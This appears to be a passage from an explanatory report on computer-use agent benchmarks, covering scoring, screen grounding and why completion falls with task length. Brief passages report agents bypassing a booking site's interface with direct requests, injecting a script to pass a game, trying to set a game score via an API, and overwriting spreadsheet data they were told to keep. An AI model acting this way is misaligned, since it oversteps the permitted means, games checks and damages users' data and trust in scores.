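On average, Sai earned about 62% of the available credit on the workflows it didn't finish. The partial work may be useful as a draft for someone to complete, but a company that planned its staffing around exceptions in 27% of workflows would have far too few people.

Cross also compared Sai with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 62.57%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.57%. Those are also partial scores, so the comparison uses the same measure for all three. But on binary completion, Sai's lead over Sol shrinks from ten points to about one, based on Snorkel AI's run of Sol, and Opus 5 moves ahead of Sai.

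The two measures can move in opposite directions for one model. When the benchmark's creators raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from medium to maximum reasoning, its partial score rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, but the number of workflows it finished fell from ten to nine, according to Steel's notes. Steel ranks agents by partial score because it separates them more clearly, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, so the two sites may put the same agents in a different order.

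### Different versions of OSWorld 2.0

Comparisons that use only partial scores can also be misleading. OSWorld 2.0 was released in June and again in August, and the August release changed both the tasks and the grading. It also has an offline subset. The table shows how much three models' scores vary with these conditions and with who ran the test. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model | Conditions | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
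|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, earlier task files | 70.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark's creators, offline subset | 70.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 68.31% | 31.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, August files with further fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, earlier task files | 66.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, August files with further fixes | 72.9% | 36.1% |
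| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at launch | 62.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.72% | 27.34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, August offline subset | 65.7% | – |

These differences are large enough to change rankings. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline subset, ahead of Opus 5's 70.2%. Anthropic's newer result for Opus 5, 75.4%, would put it ahead of Astra, but the two scores are not on the same tasks. Even in the offline comparison, OpenAI chose Astra's best result from several reasoning settings.

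Google reported 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on that subset, the best of three runs. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation were two points, choosing the best run would add about 1.7 points, which is more than the one-point gap between Argon and Opus 5. Anthropic averages five runs, so its figures don't get this boost.

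Two sources give conflicting binary completion rates for Claude Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI's write-up of a talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, published on 3 September 2026, puts the rate above 45% but does not describe the run. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, gives an average of 41.7% over five runs. The 41.7% figure is better supported because the system card describes the settings and task files behind it, whereas the talk took place less than a day after the model's release.

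Anthropic ran the test on the August release, with later fixes by the benchmark's creators and further fixes to task setup and grading that Anthropic had reported to them. It warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those from earlier releases. When Anthropic reran its older models under the same conditions, Opus 5 completed 39.6% of the workflows, about two percentage points less than Fable 5.1. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Snorkel AI's lower result for Opus 5 would have suggested a gap of ten percentage points.

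Fable 5.1 received a zero on any task where Anthropic's safety filters intervened. Its score may therefore understate what the model could do without them, although a customer would face the same filters.

### Log-ins, payments and bot defenses

Websites copied for a benchmark are meant for agents to use, but a real shop or airline may not want agents on its site. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports that only a few of the agents tested got past every bot defense, and that agents advertised as hard to detect didn't necessarily do better.

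Tests on live sites often avoid such obstacles. *CAP* (2026), a set of 420 tasks on 108 live websites, leaves out real purchases, private account data and actions such as sending emails, both for safety and to make the tests repeatable. According to Epoch AI, most testers also leave out OSWorld's Google Drive tasks because of difficulties with Google accounts. In one hotel booking task in OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to select a suite and stop before the page where the user enters personal information.

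*ClawBench* (2026) tests agents with everyday tasks on real websites. It gives them payment details, but the payments are set up to fail. An agent passes if it clicks the payment button and does everything else correctly. A pass shows that an agent can reach the end of a checkout, but not that it can handle a declined card or a bank's request for a security code.

In *Agentic Capability Report*, Kazlauskas (2026) rated 45 browser tools on ten abilities, with up to two points for each. Completing a purchase had the lowest average, at 0.43 points. The scores are based mainly on how clearly each vendor describes a feature, so the low average shows that few vendors promise to complete purchases. It doesn't measure how often the tools fail. The survey comes from Decodo, which sells proxy and web-scraping services and so has a commercial interest in the obstacles that automated visitors face.

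Decodo's staff also tried some of the tools and lowered the scores of five. Fellou, which had the highest score for documentation, got stuck on complicated pages and couldn't get past CAPTCHAs. Devin finished two of ten tasks. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but the results show how far a product can fall short of its description.

A user can remove some of these obstacles by signing in beforehand and solving a CAPTCHA when the agent stops. The agent is then no longer working unattended, so a benchmark score for unattended work doesn't measure how reliable it is with this help.

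### What ordinary users ask for

Benchmark designers choose tasks they can set up and check. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users choose the tasks instead. Each user picked a Windows or Ubuntu computer, prepared it with files or websites, and wrote a request. Two unnamed agents attempted the task on identical virtual machines. The user watched recordings of both runs, voted for the better one and marked whether each was correct.

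After removing duplicate, off-topic and otherwise invalid entries, Wang and colleagues had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The platform had 1,058 users in all, of whom 821 were paid participants. They converted the votes to Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If agents A and B have ratings *E*_A and *E*_B, the chance that a user prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

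Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 1167, and Operator was fourth with 1064. Those ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4 has about a 64% chance of winning a vote between the two. GPT-5 was eighth, though it had only 108 votes.

Several of the best agents on OSWorld changed places in this ranking. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often did well on scripted benchmarks but chose or used those tools badly on users' requests. They also divided 1,000 requests into those that resembled OSWorld tasks and those that didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, while UI-TARS-1.5, a model built for computer use, ranked higher on the OSWorld-like requests than on the others. That would be expected if UI-TARS-1.5's training suited the benchmark better than the variety of things people ask for.

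However, users' own requests were not always harder than benchmark tasks. Users marked 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as correct, while it scored 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified. The corresponding figures were 52.3% and 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 37.4% and 31.3% for Operator. The two Claude models were 8.3 points apart on OSWorld-Verified but only 0.3 points apart in users' judgments.

Some of the higher rates may reflect easier requests or more lenient judges. A person watching a recording could miss an error in a file that never appears on screen, while a script might catch it. Wang and colleagues had three people label each of 100 runs, and their judgments of correctness agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all have missed errors that none of them could see. Users preferred agents that asked sensible questions and corrected their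 own mistakes, even when another agent completed about as much of the task.

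## Seeing the screen and acting on it

Dong and colleagues found that most of the failures that benchmarks record are the agent's own mistakes. The agent may choose the wrong action, or choose the right one but carry it out badly, for example by clicking beside a button or dragging a slider too far. Newer models miss far fewer buttons on a still screen than 2025 models did, but agents tested in 2026 still had trouble with controls that need dragging and with anything that moves.

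### From "press Save" to a click

Suppose a model has decided to press Save in a drawing program. If it works from a screenshot, grounding takes four steps.

1. The harness captures the screen and may shrink the image before passing it to the model.
2. The model looks for the region that matches its intention. It may have to tell "Save" from "Save As", or recognize an icon that has no text.
3. The model writes down a point inside that region as two numbers.
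4. The harness converts the numbers to a position on the full-size screen and sends a click there. The operating system delivers the click to whatever is at that position by then.

Shrinking the image makes small targets harder to hit. If the harness halves the width and height of a 3840 × 2160 screen, an icon 16 pixels wide is 8 pixels wide in the model's image. If the model's answer is 5 pixels off center in that image, the click lands 10 pixels off center on the screen, outside the icon.

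A model that uses the accessibility tree selects an element by its identifier, so it doesn't have to work out the click coordinates. It still has to choose the right element, and the tree has to contain that element.

ScreenSpot-Pro tests only grounding. The model gets a high-resolution screenshot of professional software and a description of one target, and must return a point inside that target. When Li, Meng and colleagues published the test in 2025, the best model they tried hit 18.9% of the targets. OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, both without tools, and lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.3%. GPT-6 Astra missed about two-thirds fewer targets than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured these scores itself and published the best result at any reasoning effort, so a user on ordinary settings may see more misses.

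In a real run, an agent that misses a click may lose only one step, because the next screenshot shows that nothing happened and the agent can try again. A click on a neighboring button can do more damage. ScreenSpot-Pro also tests only single points on still images, and many controls need more than one click.

### Which controls agents can operate

Developers build many web pages from ready-made components such as buttons, date pickers and sliders. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 97 kinds of component, with 30 tasks for each. A person needed a median of two steps and an average of 4.8 seconds per task, and agents were allowed 20 steps. In one task, the page has three similar small tables, and the agent must filter the one labeled Invoices to show late payments in euros, then click that table's Apply button. A script checks whether the change took effect,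 so an agent that picks the right filters but doesn't click Apply fails.

Six of the models attempted the tasks using several ways of seeing the screen and acting on it. The table below shows their average pass rates for the five hardest and three easiest of the 14 component families. In the second result column, the model had the accessibility tree as well as a screenshot and chose elements by identifier. Browser-Use is an open-source framework that also gives the model a text version of the page's structure and lets it act on elements directly. It allows up to four actions per step, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

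| Component family | Examples | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop | Task boards, resizable columns | 57.4% | 72.1% | 29.7% |
| Continuous values | Sliders, color pickers | 56.2% | 53.8% | 74.0% |
| Advanced editors | Rich text, code | 46.4% | 67.8% | 83.6% |
| Date and time | Calendars, time pickers | 59.4% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Expanding and scrolling content | Accordions, window splitters | 68.3% | 76.0% | 80.1% |
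| Simple choices | Checkboxes, switches | 79.0% | 85.7% | 97.2% |
| Overlays | Dialogs, tooltips | 80.7% | 91.0% | 96.4% |
| Commands and navigation | Buttons, links, tabs | 83.1% | 96.1% | 97.3% |

Agents are good at buttons, links and checkboxes but worst at controls that a person adjusts with one short drag. Averaged over all the models and methods in the table, including a variant with numbered boxes on the screenshot, agents passed 24.4% of tasks with resizable columns, 38.3% with window splitters and 39.9% with two-ended sliders. People needed fewer than two steps for each of these.

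Agents often find the right control but can't operate it. In one task, the agent had to drag a server's load meter to 42%. The bar is about 100 pixels long, so each percentage point is about one pixel. GPT-5.4 mini picked the right bar from the start, dragged it from 15% to about 28% in smaller and smaller nudges, and ran out of steps. In editable tables, agents found the right row but failed to open the cell for editing or to save what they typed.

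Guan and colleagues used a program to sort 8,864 failed runs from five models by cause. Around 20% were calibration errors like the one with the load meter. Another 20% came from losing a temporary state, such as a menu that closed or a text selection that disappeared before the agent used it. In about 12%, the agent didn't confirm its change, and in only 11%, it went for the wrong target. But the program started from a default cause for each kind of component, which biased it toward classifying slider failures as calibration errors. A language model also classified the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using a list of causes with no category for calibration, and attributed 31.6% of them to wrong targets.

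More than half of the failed runs ended with the agent repeating an action, usually as a result of another error. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini had to reorder a column of cards to match a reference picture. It misread the picture, treated the cards as already in order, and spent all 20 steps declaring the task complete without dragging anything.

### Page structure or pixels alone

The same model can perform very differently depending on whether it gets the accessibility tree or only screenshots. GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the ComponentBench tasks with the tree and 48.9% without it. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, fell from 77.0% to 50.5%. But Gemini 3 Flash lost only about four points, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better from screenshots alone, with 83.8% against 81.5%. The tree gives a model more to read and also saves it from having to work out where on the screen to click, so these figures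 don't show which benefit matters more.

Page structure helps most on cluttered pages. With medium clutter around the component, the average pass rate from screenshots alone was 14.3 points lower than with no clutter, while the rate with the tree was almost unchanged. GPT-5.4's small advantage without the tree came from clean pages, where its pass rate was 86.1% from screenshots and 81.6% with the tree. At medium clutter, the rates were 72.6% and 82.3%. An agent that uses only screenshots can therefore look more reliable in a demonstration on a clean page than it would be on a cluttered business dashboard.

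These models are older than the best ones of late 2026. Guan and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but only on a harder set of 912 tasks. It passed 65.4% from screenshots and took an average of 67 seconds per solved task, compared with about 7 seconds for a person. The results may also be somewhat low, because the harness showed no mouse pointer and did not use the model developers' own computer-use tools. A model with GPT-6 Astra's grounding should pick fewer wrong targets, but a high ScreenSpot-Pro score is no evidence that a model can drag a slider to an exact value.

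### A pop-up that moves

Some failures happen even when the model reads the screenshot correctly. In Task 052 of *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent has to choose a Deluxe Suite at the hotel Le Meurice on the booking site TravelHub. A pop-up offering $88 off covers part of the search results and keeps moving. The agent sees the Close button, works out its coordinates and clicks, but the button has moved by then. The next screenshot shows the pop-up in a new place, and the agent misses again.

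The cause is the delay between looking and acting. If the button is *w* pixels wide, moves sideways at *v* pixels per second, and the click comes *d* seconds after the screenshot, then a click aimed at the button's center misses when

$$v\,d > \frac{w}{2}$$

After a five-second delay, a click aimed at the center of a 30-pixel-wide button will miss if the button has been moving faster than 3 pixels per second. More reasoning lengthens the delay and makes a miss more likely.

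Yuan and colleagues call this a structural limit of agents that work from separate screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 still got past the pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 also reached it, but only by reading the site's code and sending requests directly to the site, which also raises safety questions.

Scores on such tasks can hide the timing problem. OSWorld 2.0 has six tasks with continuously changing screens, of which GPT-5.5 completed three, Opus 4.7 two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 none. One of the six is Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over obstacles. GPT-5.5 passed it by adding a script to the page to read the game's pixels and press the keys. The script could react without waiting for the model to look at another screenshot, so the pass doesn't show that the model itself can keep up with a moving screen.

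### A part that only looks right

In Task 103, the agent gets an engineering drawing of a support bracket and a reference picture, and must build an accurate 3D model in FreeCAD, a computer-aided design program. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe in detail, the agent studied the drawing, then built the bracket with a Python script inside FreeCAD. It compared the result with the reference picture and rewrote the script twice. After 202 steps it had a recognizable bracket, with the overall size and most of the holes right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the U-shaped slots were inaccurate. The run received a partial score of 35%.

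The agent failed to keep track of which number in the drawing belonged to which feature, and of how to check each one in the finished model. Clicking accuracy mattered little here, since a script can set any dimension exactly. Looking at the result was a poor substitute for measuring it. If a bracket 100 millimeters wide takes up 400 pixels on the screen, an error of 0.2 millimeters is less than one pixel, so an agent would have to measure the model to catch it.

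### A video seen as still pictures

In Task 055, the agent gets three raw clips and a finished video, which it has to reproduce frame for frame in the editing program Shotcut. It can't watch the video, so it extracts individual frames with a command-line program and guesses the edits from those. The frames show which clips and captions appear, but not exactly where a cut falls, how long a transition lasts or how fast the text moves.

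An agent that takes one frame per second from a video running at 30 frames per second misses 29 of every 30 frames, so it can miss a half-second transition entirely. Taking more frames would help, but the agent would have to process many more images.

The same weakness appears in Task 053, where the agent has to black out every spider in a 19-second, 1,158-frame game recording. In one run, it looked at a sample of the frames and wrote a script that placed 14 timed black boxes. Around 8.5 seconds in, the spider was on the left and the box was on the right. At other points, the boxes were so large that they covered much of the background. The run received a partial score of 69%.

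In Task 055, the agents also failed to fully rebuild the Shotcut project's timeline, which records where each clip starts and ends and how one leads into the next. GPT-5.5 aimed for a video that looked similar and didn't rebuild the timeline. Opus 4.7 kept repairing its project but rebuilt only part of the timeline. Even if the exported video looked good, an editor would need the timeline to lengthen a transition.

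### Using the interface or writing code

Agents differ widely in how much they use the visible interface. Yuan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let programs exchange data without a screen. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on these and about the same share on the interface. The estimates are based on labels that GPT-5.5 produced and people checked.

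Counting each run's main method gives a similar result. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code in 77 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in 15. Opus mixed code and interface actions in 51 tasks and worked mostly through the interface in 29. These estimates come from one run per model, so they describe those runs but are weaker evidence of which method works best.

Code is faster when the data has a regular structure and the user needs only the result. A short script can fill a thousand blank spreadsheet cells as easily as ten, without having to locate each cell on the screen. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 generated about a quarter as many tokens per task as Opus 4.7 with batched actions. Their partial scores were nearly equal, but Opus finished more workflows, 18.2% against 13.0%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to code alone.

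An agent that edits a document with code can damage parts the user needs intact. In one purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 directly edited the compressed text files that make up an Excel workbook and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone, instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact in the same task but missed an approval. A script that changes the underlying files also skips any checks the spreadsheet program would have made.

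An agent can produce a slide that looks right but doesn't work as a document. In Task 058, the agent has to follow a video tutorial and build an animated slide with the Morph effect in WPS Presentation, a program similar to PowerPoint. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the effects in the tutorial, but it delivered a series of rendered images that the user could play without being able to edit the objects. Opus 4.7 stayed in the program, searching and editing by hand, but also failed because its pictures only approximated the required objects.

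The choice of method should therefore depend on what the user will do with the result. If someone wants only a total from a spreadsheet, a script that reads the file is fine. If colleagues will keep editing the workbook, the agent has to preserve its formulas, formatting and protected cells, which is often safer to do through the spreadsheet program.

### Whether avoiding the interface is a weakness

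Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that agents write code because they are bad at using screens. For a person, clicking a button is much easier than working out a website's hidden API. The article argues that an agent would simply click if it could, because clicking would be cheaper and more reliable. Its examples include GPT-5.5's hotel booking and a run in which Opus 4.7 tried to set its score in the dinosaur game through an API. The article also cites WebGames, a benchmark of simple tasks that need a web user's reaction time and motor control. People pass more than 95% of them, and models do far worse.

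Steelman Labs has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it is developing a rival design, in which one model plans and a separate, faster one handles the mouse and keyboard. But the hotel booking supports the diagnosis, since GPT-5.5 turned to the site's code after repeated trouble with the moving pop-up and with buttons that didn't respond.

But the argument depends on the assumption that what is easy for a person is also easy for a model. A ten-line script may be easier than forty clicks for a model trained on large amounts of code. Most users care more about a correct result than about how the agent got it, so on this view, finding a shorter correct route is a strength.

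Some measurements support this reply. On ComponentBench, GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of 83.8% working from screenshots and 90.4% with Browser-Use, although the extra actions per step account for part of that gain. So a model that handles the screen well can still benefit from direct access to a page. Opus 4.7 also made meaningful use of the interface in 87 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks, which doesn't fit the claim that agents mostly avoid it.

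GPT-5.5's preference for code seems to have helped it avoid some visual mistakes. Yuan and colleagues found that it misread or mishandled the screen in 22 tasks, compared with 50 for Opus 4.7. Yet both models left something wrong in the final result in about 85% of tasks, which suggests that trouble with the screen is not the main obstacle.

The reply holds only where a correct shorter route exists, and for some actions there may not be one. On ComponentBench's drag-and-drop tasks, Browser-Use was the worst method, with an average pass rate of 29.7%, because acting on page elements directly can't reproduce a real drag. Models that saw only a screenshot and moved the mouse had a pass rate of 57.4%.

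## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. The simplest model of this effect treats every step as a separate gamble. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what came before, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing a task of *n* steps is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld average about 30 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al.) reports an average of 318 for Claude Opus 4.7 when it took one action at a time.

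The model matches the overall scores well. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the workflows in those runs, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.994. With the same *p*, an agent would complete 83% of 30-step tasks, and the leading agents of June 2026 scored between 79% and 83% on the original OSWorld. However, a model with one adjustable number can easily match two averages, and this one is much worse at predicting how many checks an agent passes within a task.

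### Mistakes that come in clusters

Claude Opus 4.8's scores on OSWorld 2.0 don't fit a model in which all checks have equal weight and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability. The benchmark applies about 27 checks to each task, and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. Under the model, an agent with that completion rate would pass each check about 94% of the time, because 0.94 to the 27th power is roughly 0.2, and its partial score would also be about 94%. An agent that passed each check 54.8% of the time would complete about one task in 11 million.

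The failed checks therefore come in clusters. Opus 4.8 passed every check in about a fifth of the workflows and averaged only 43% of the credit on the rest. This may be because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others, or because an early mistake, such as opening the wrong booking, spoils everything that depends on it.

In principle, early mistakes could account for most of the clustering. Suppose the risk of a fatal mistake is constant throughout a task and the agent earns no credit after making one. Its partial score would then depend only on its completion rate *P*:

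$$\text{partial score} = \frac{1-P}{-\ln P} = \frac{1-0.206}{1.58} \approx 0.50$$

That is close to Opus 4.8's score of 54.8%. The two scores alone can't show which explanation is right, but other research supports both.

Tasks of similar length can differ in how reliably an agent completes them. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, runs agents several times on each of its software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs of a task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

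Mistakes also tend to lead to more mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of coding, command-line and science tasks, using human annotations of the first mistake. In the coding and command-line runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. None of these agents used a graphical interface, so the exact figures may not apply to computer use.

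Even a 30.5% recovery rate contradicts the model's assumption that agents never repair a mistake. The model also treats every step as equally important, although nearly 14% of the actions in the OSWorld 2.0 runs were just waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person. The paper also notes that *n* depends on mistakes, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

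*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests this more directly by giving agents tasks both singly and in chains. The agents work through programming interfaces instead of screens. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which always checks the last task in a chain but checks earlier results only when later tasks depend on them. The rest may arise because a model that completes the early tasks in a chain tends to complete the later ones too.

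### Constant risk over time

Toby Ord proposed a version of the model based on time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He measured a task's length by how long it takes a person. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of that time, an agent has a half-life *h*, and its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Success therefore falls more gradually with length than it would if the risk were constant.

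Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task stays constant. Suppose that an agent's chance of success halves every 10 minutes on half of its tasks and every 100 minutes on the others. Its average success rate falls by 28% over the first 10 minutes, but by only 7% between tasks of 100 and 110 minutes, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier tasks.

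Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao analyzed METR's runs and, for every model, found no clear evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task. That result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that separate runs of a task are independent.

### Completion by task length

On OSWorld 2.0, two annotators estimated how long each workflow would take a skilled person, usually as a range such as 10 to 30 minutes. Yuan and colleagues used the combined estimates to divide the workflows into five groups. The table shows the share of each group that four of the June models fully completed.

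| Time for a skilled person | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

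GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the shortest tasks. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest tasks. The breakdown by task length does not include Opus 4.8, the best model overall in June.

A constant risk of failure per minute doesn't fit these results. Even if every task in the first group took the full 45 minutes, GPT-5.5's 24% success rate there would imply a rate of at most 0.24², or about 6%, on tasks of 90 minutes or more. But it completed four of the 24 tasks in the 90-to-137-minute group, or 16.7%. Its success rate fell only slightly through that group, then dropped sharply on longer tasks.

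The groups are small, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. For example, an agent able to complete 16% of the longest tasks would still fail all 17 of them about one time in 20. The decline is more certain when groups are combined, as GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes but only one of the 38 longer ones.

The longer tasks may also be harder for reasons other than their length. Testing agents on the same tasks at different lengths would isolate the effect of length. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites research that tested web agents on short versions of tasks and on the same tasks placed inside a longer interaction history. Success rates reached 40% to 50% on the short versions but could fall below 10% on the long ones. The agents mostly lost track of their goal or got stuck in loops, even though the model still had the information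 it needed.

The overall scores of newer models don't show whether they can complete the longest workflows. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 41.7% is equivalent to completing 45 of the 108 workflows. Since 46 workflows take less than 90 minutes, a model could reach that score without completing any longer ones. In a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan again said that success falls as tasks get longer, but the published account of the talk doesn't break down newer models' results by task length.

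### What extra steps and reasoning buy

Agents that fail long tasks only because they run out of steps would succeed with a higher limit. The table compares Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at the three step limits used on OSWorld 2.0. The results come from Yuan and colleagues, Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. Opus 4.7 took one action per step, while GPT-5.5 could take several.

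| Step limit | Opus 4.7, completed | Opus 4.7, partial score | GPT-5.5, completed | GPT-5.5, partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% | 20.3% | 13.0% | 46.7% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 39.8% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| 500 | 13.9% | 49.1% | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Raising the limit from 150 to 300 steps increased Opus 4.7's completed workflows from five to 14. The next 200 steps added mostly partial credit. GPT-5.5 gained little because it usually stopped well before the limit, averaging 95 steps per task. A lack of steps or time seriously limited only one of its 108 runs, compared with 26 for Opus 4.7.

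Partial credit rises faster than the completion rate because every additional check passed counts toward it, while a task is complete only when all its checks pass. Suppose an agent filling in a form has passed 13 of 27 equal checks and uses its extra steps to pass seven more. Its partial score rises from 48% to 74%, but the task is still incomplete until it passes the remaining seven. If it failed some of those because it misread a number early on, continuing with the rest of the form won't help.

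Extra reasoning likewise raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score but not the number of workflows it finished. Yuan and colleagues conclude that more computation improves partial scores but not completion. Their comparison between models fits that conclusion less well. Opus 4.8 generated about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, and its lead was larger in completion (7.6 points) than in partial score (5.3 points). The two models differ in other ways, so Opus 4.8 may be better at finishing workflows for reasons other than its extra tokens.

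Changing how an agent keeps track of its work can help more than giving it extra steps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that records the state of the task. With this harness, Qwen 3.7 Plus completed nine OSWorld 2.0 workflows instead of three (8.3% instead of 2.8%), and its partial score rose from 21.5% to 35.2%. The model was the same, so its earlier failures were not all due to a lack of basic skill. The harness also gives the model several roles, which may account for some of the gain.

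### Short tasks that are hard for agents

METR's main measure of an AI system is its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it has an even chance of completing. As in Ord's model, the length is the time a person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR estimates the horizon *h* by fitting a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

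The slope *β* measures how strongly success depends on length. On METR's software and research tasks it averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that, as of March 2025, time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks but were growing at a similar rate. However, METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume that success depended on task length as strongly there as on its own tasks.

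The OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that task length is a weaker guide to difficulty in computer use. Yuan and colleagues classed a task as easy for people if it took less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. They classed it as easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 70%, and hard if it was below 30%. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11.1% were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for them. Agents still did worse on longer tasks, with 76.3% of those over two hours classed as hard for them.

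Some short tasks are hard because they require quick reactions or careful visual checking, as with the moving pop-up on the hotel booking site. METR's researchers also noticed in their 2025 software tests that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves. Both conditions are common in office work. A time horizon of several hours on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a half-hour job involving a mailbox and a web form.

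However, the 11.1% figure makes the mismatch look more precise than it is. The reported percentages fit a group of only nine short tasks, with one easy for agents and four hard. The average also includes weak models such as MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7 Plus. If three strong models scored 100% on a task and two weak ones scored 20%, the average would be 68%, and the task would not count as easy.

### Long repetitive work

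A long task can consist of many connected decisions or of one short job done many times. The OSWorld 2.0 expense claim is the first kind, because the agent reads an account code in the policy document at step 9 and needs it for the form almost 300 steps later. METR makes a similar distinction and counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide the work.

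*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 repetitive tasks of about 50 to 200 steps each. A typical task is to enter a stack of receipts into an expense report, mark a class's exam papers or add a set of travel bookings to an insurance claim. The agent prepares the form, processes each item in much the same way, then completes any final steps, such as filling in a summary or emailing the result. The items are not fully independent because they share a form, so one wrong amount also makes the total wrong.

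The best agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer-use tools. The table shows the share of fields, items and whole tasks that it got right.

| Agent and tasks | Fields | Items | Whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, tasks that take people up to 100 steps | 70.1% | 54.9% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4, tasks that take people 100 to 200 steps | 66.5% | 47.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 68.3% | 51.4% | 11.5% |
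| People, all tasks | 88.4% | 80.5% | 82.6% |

GPT-5.4 was only slightly less accurate on each field in the longer tasks than in the shorter ones, but its completion rate was less than half as high. This fits the compounding model, since a longer task has more items to get right. However, its mistakes were not independent. If it got each item right 51.4% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete less than 4% of five-item tasks, even if they required no closing work.

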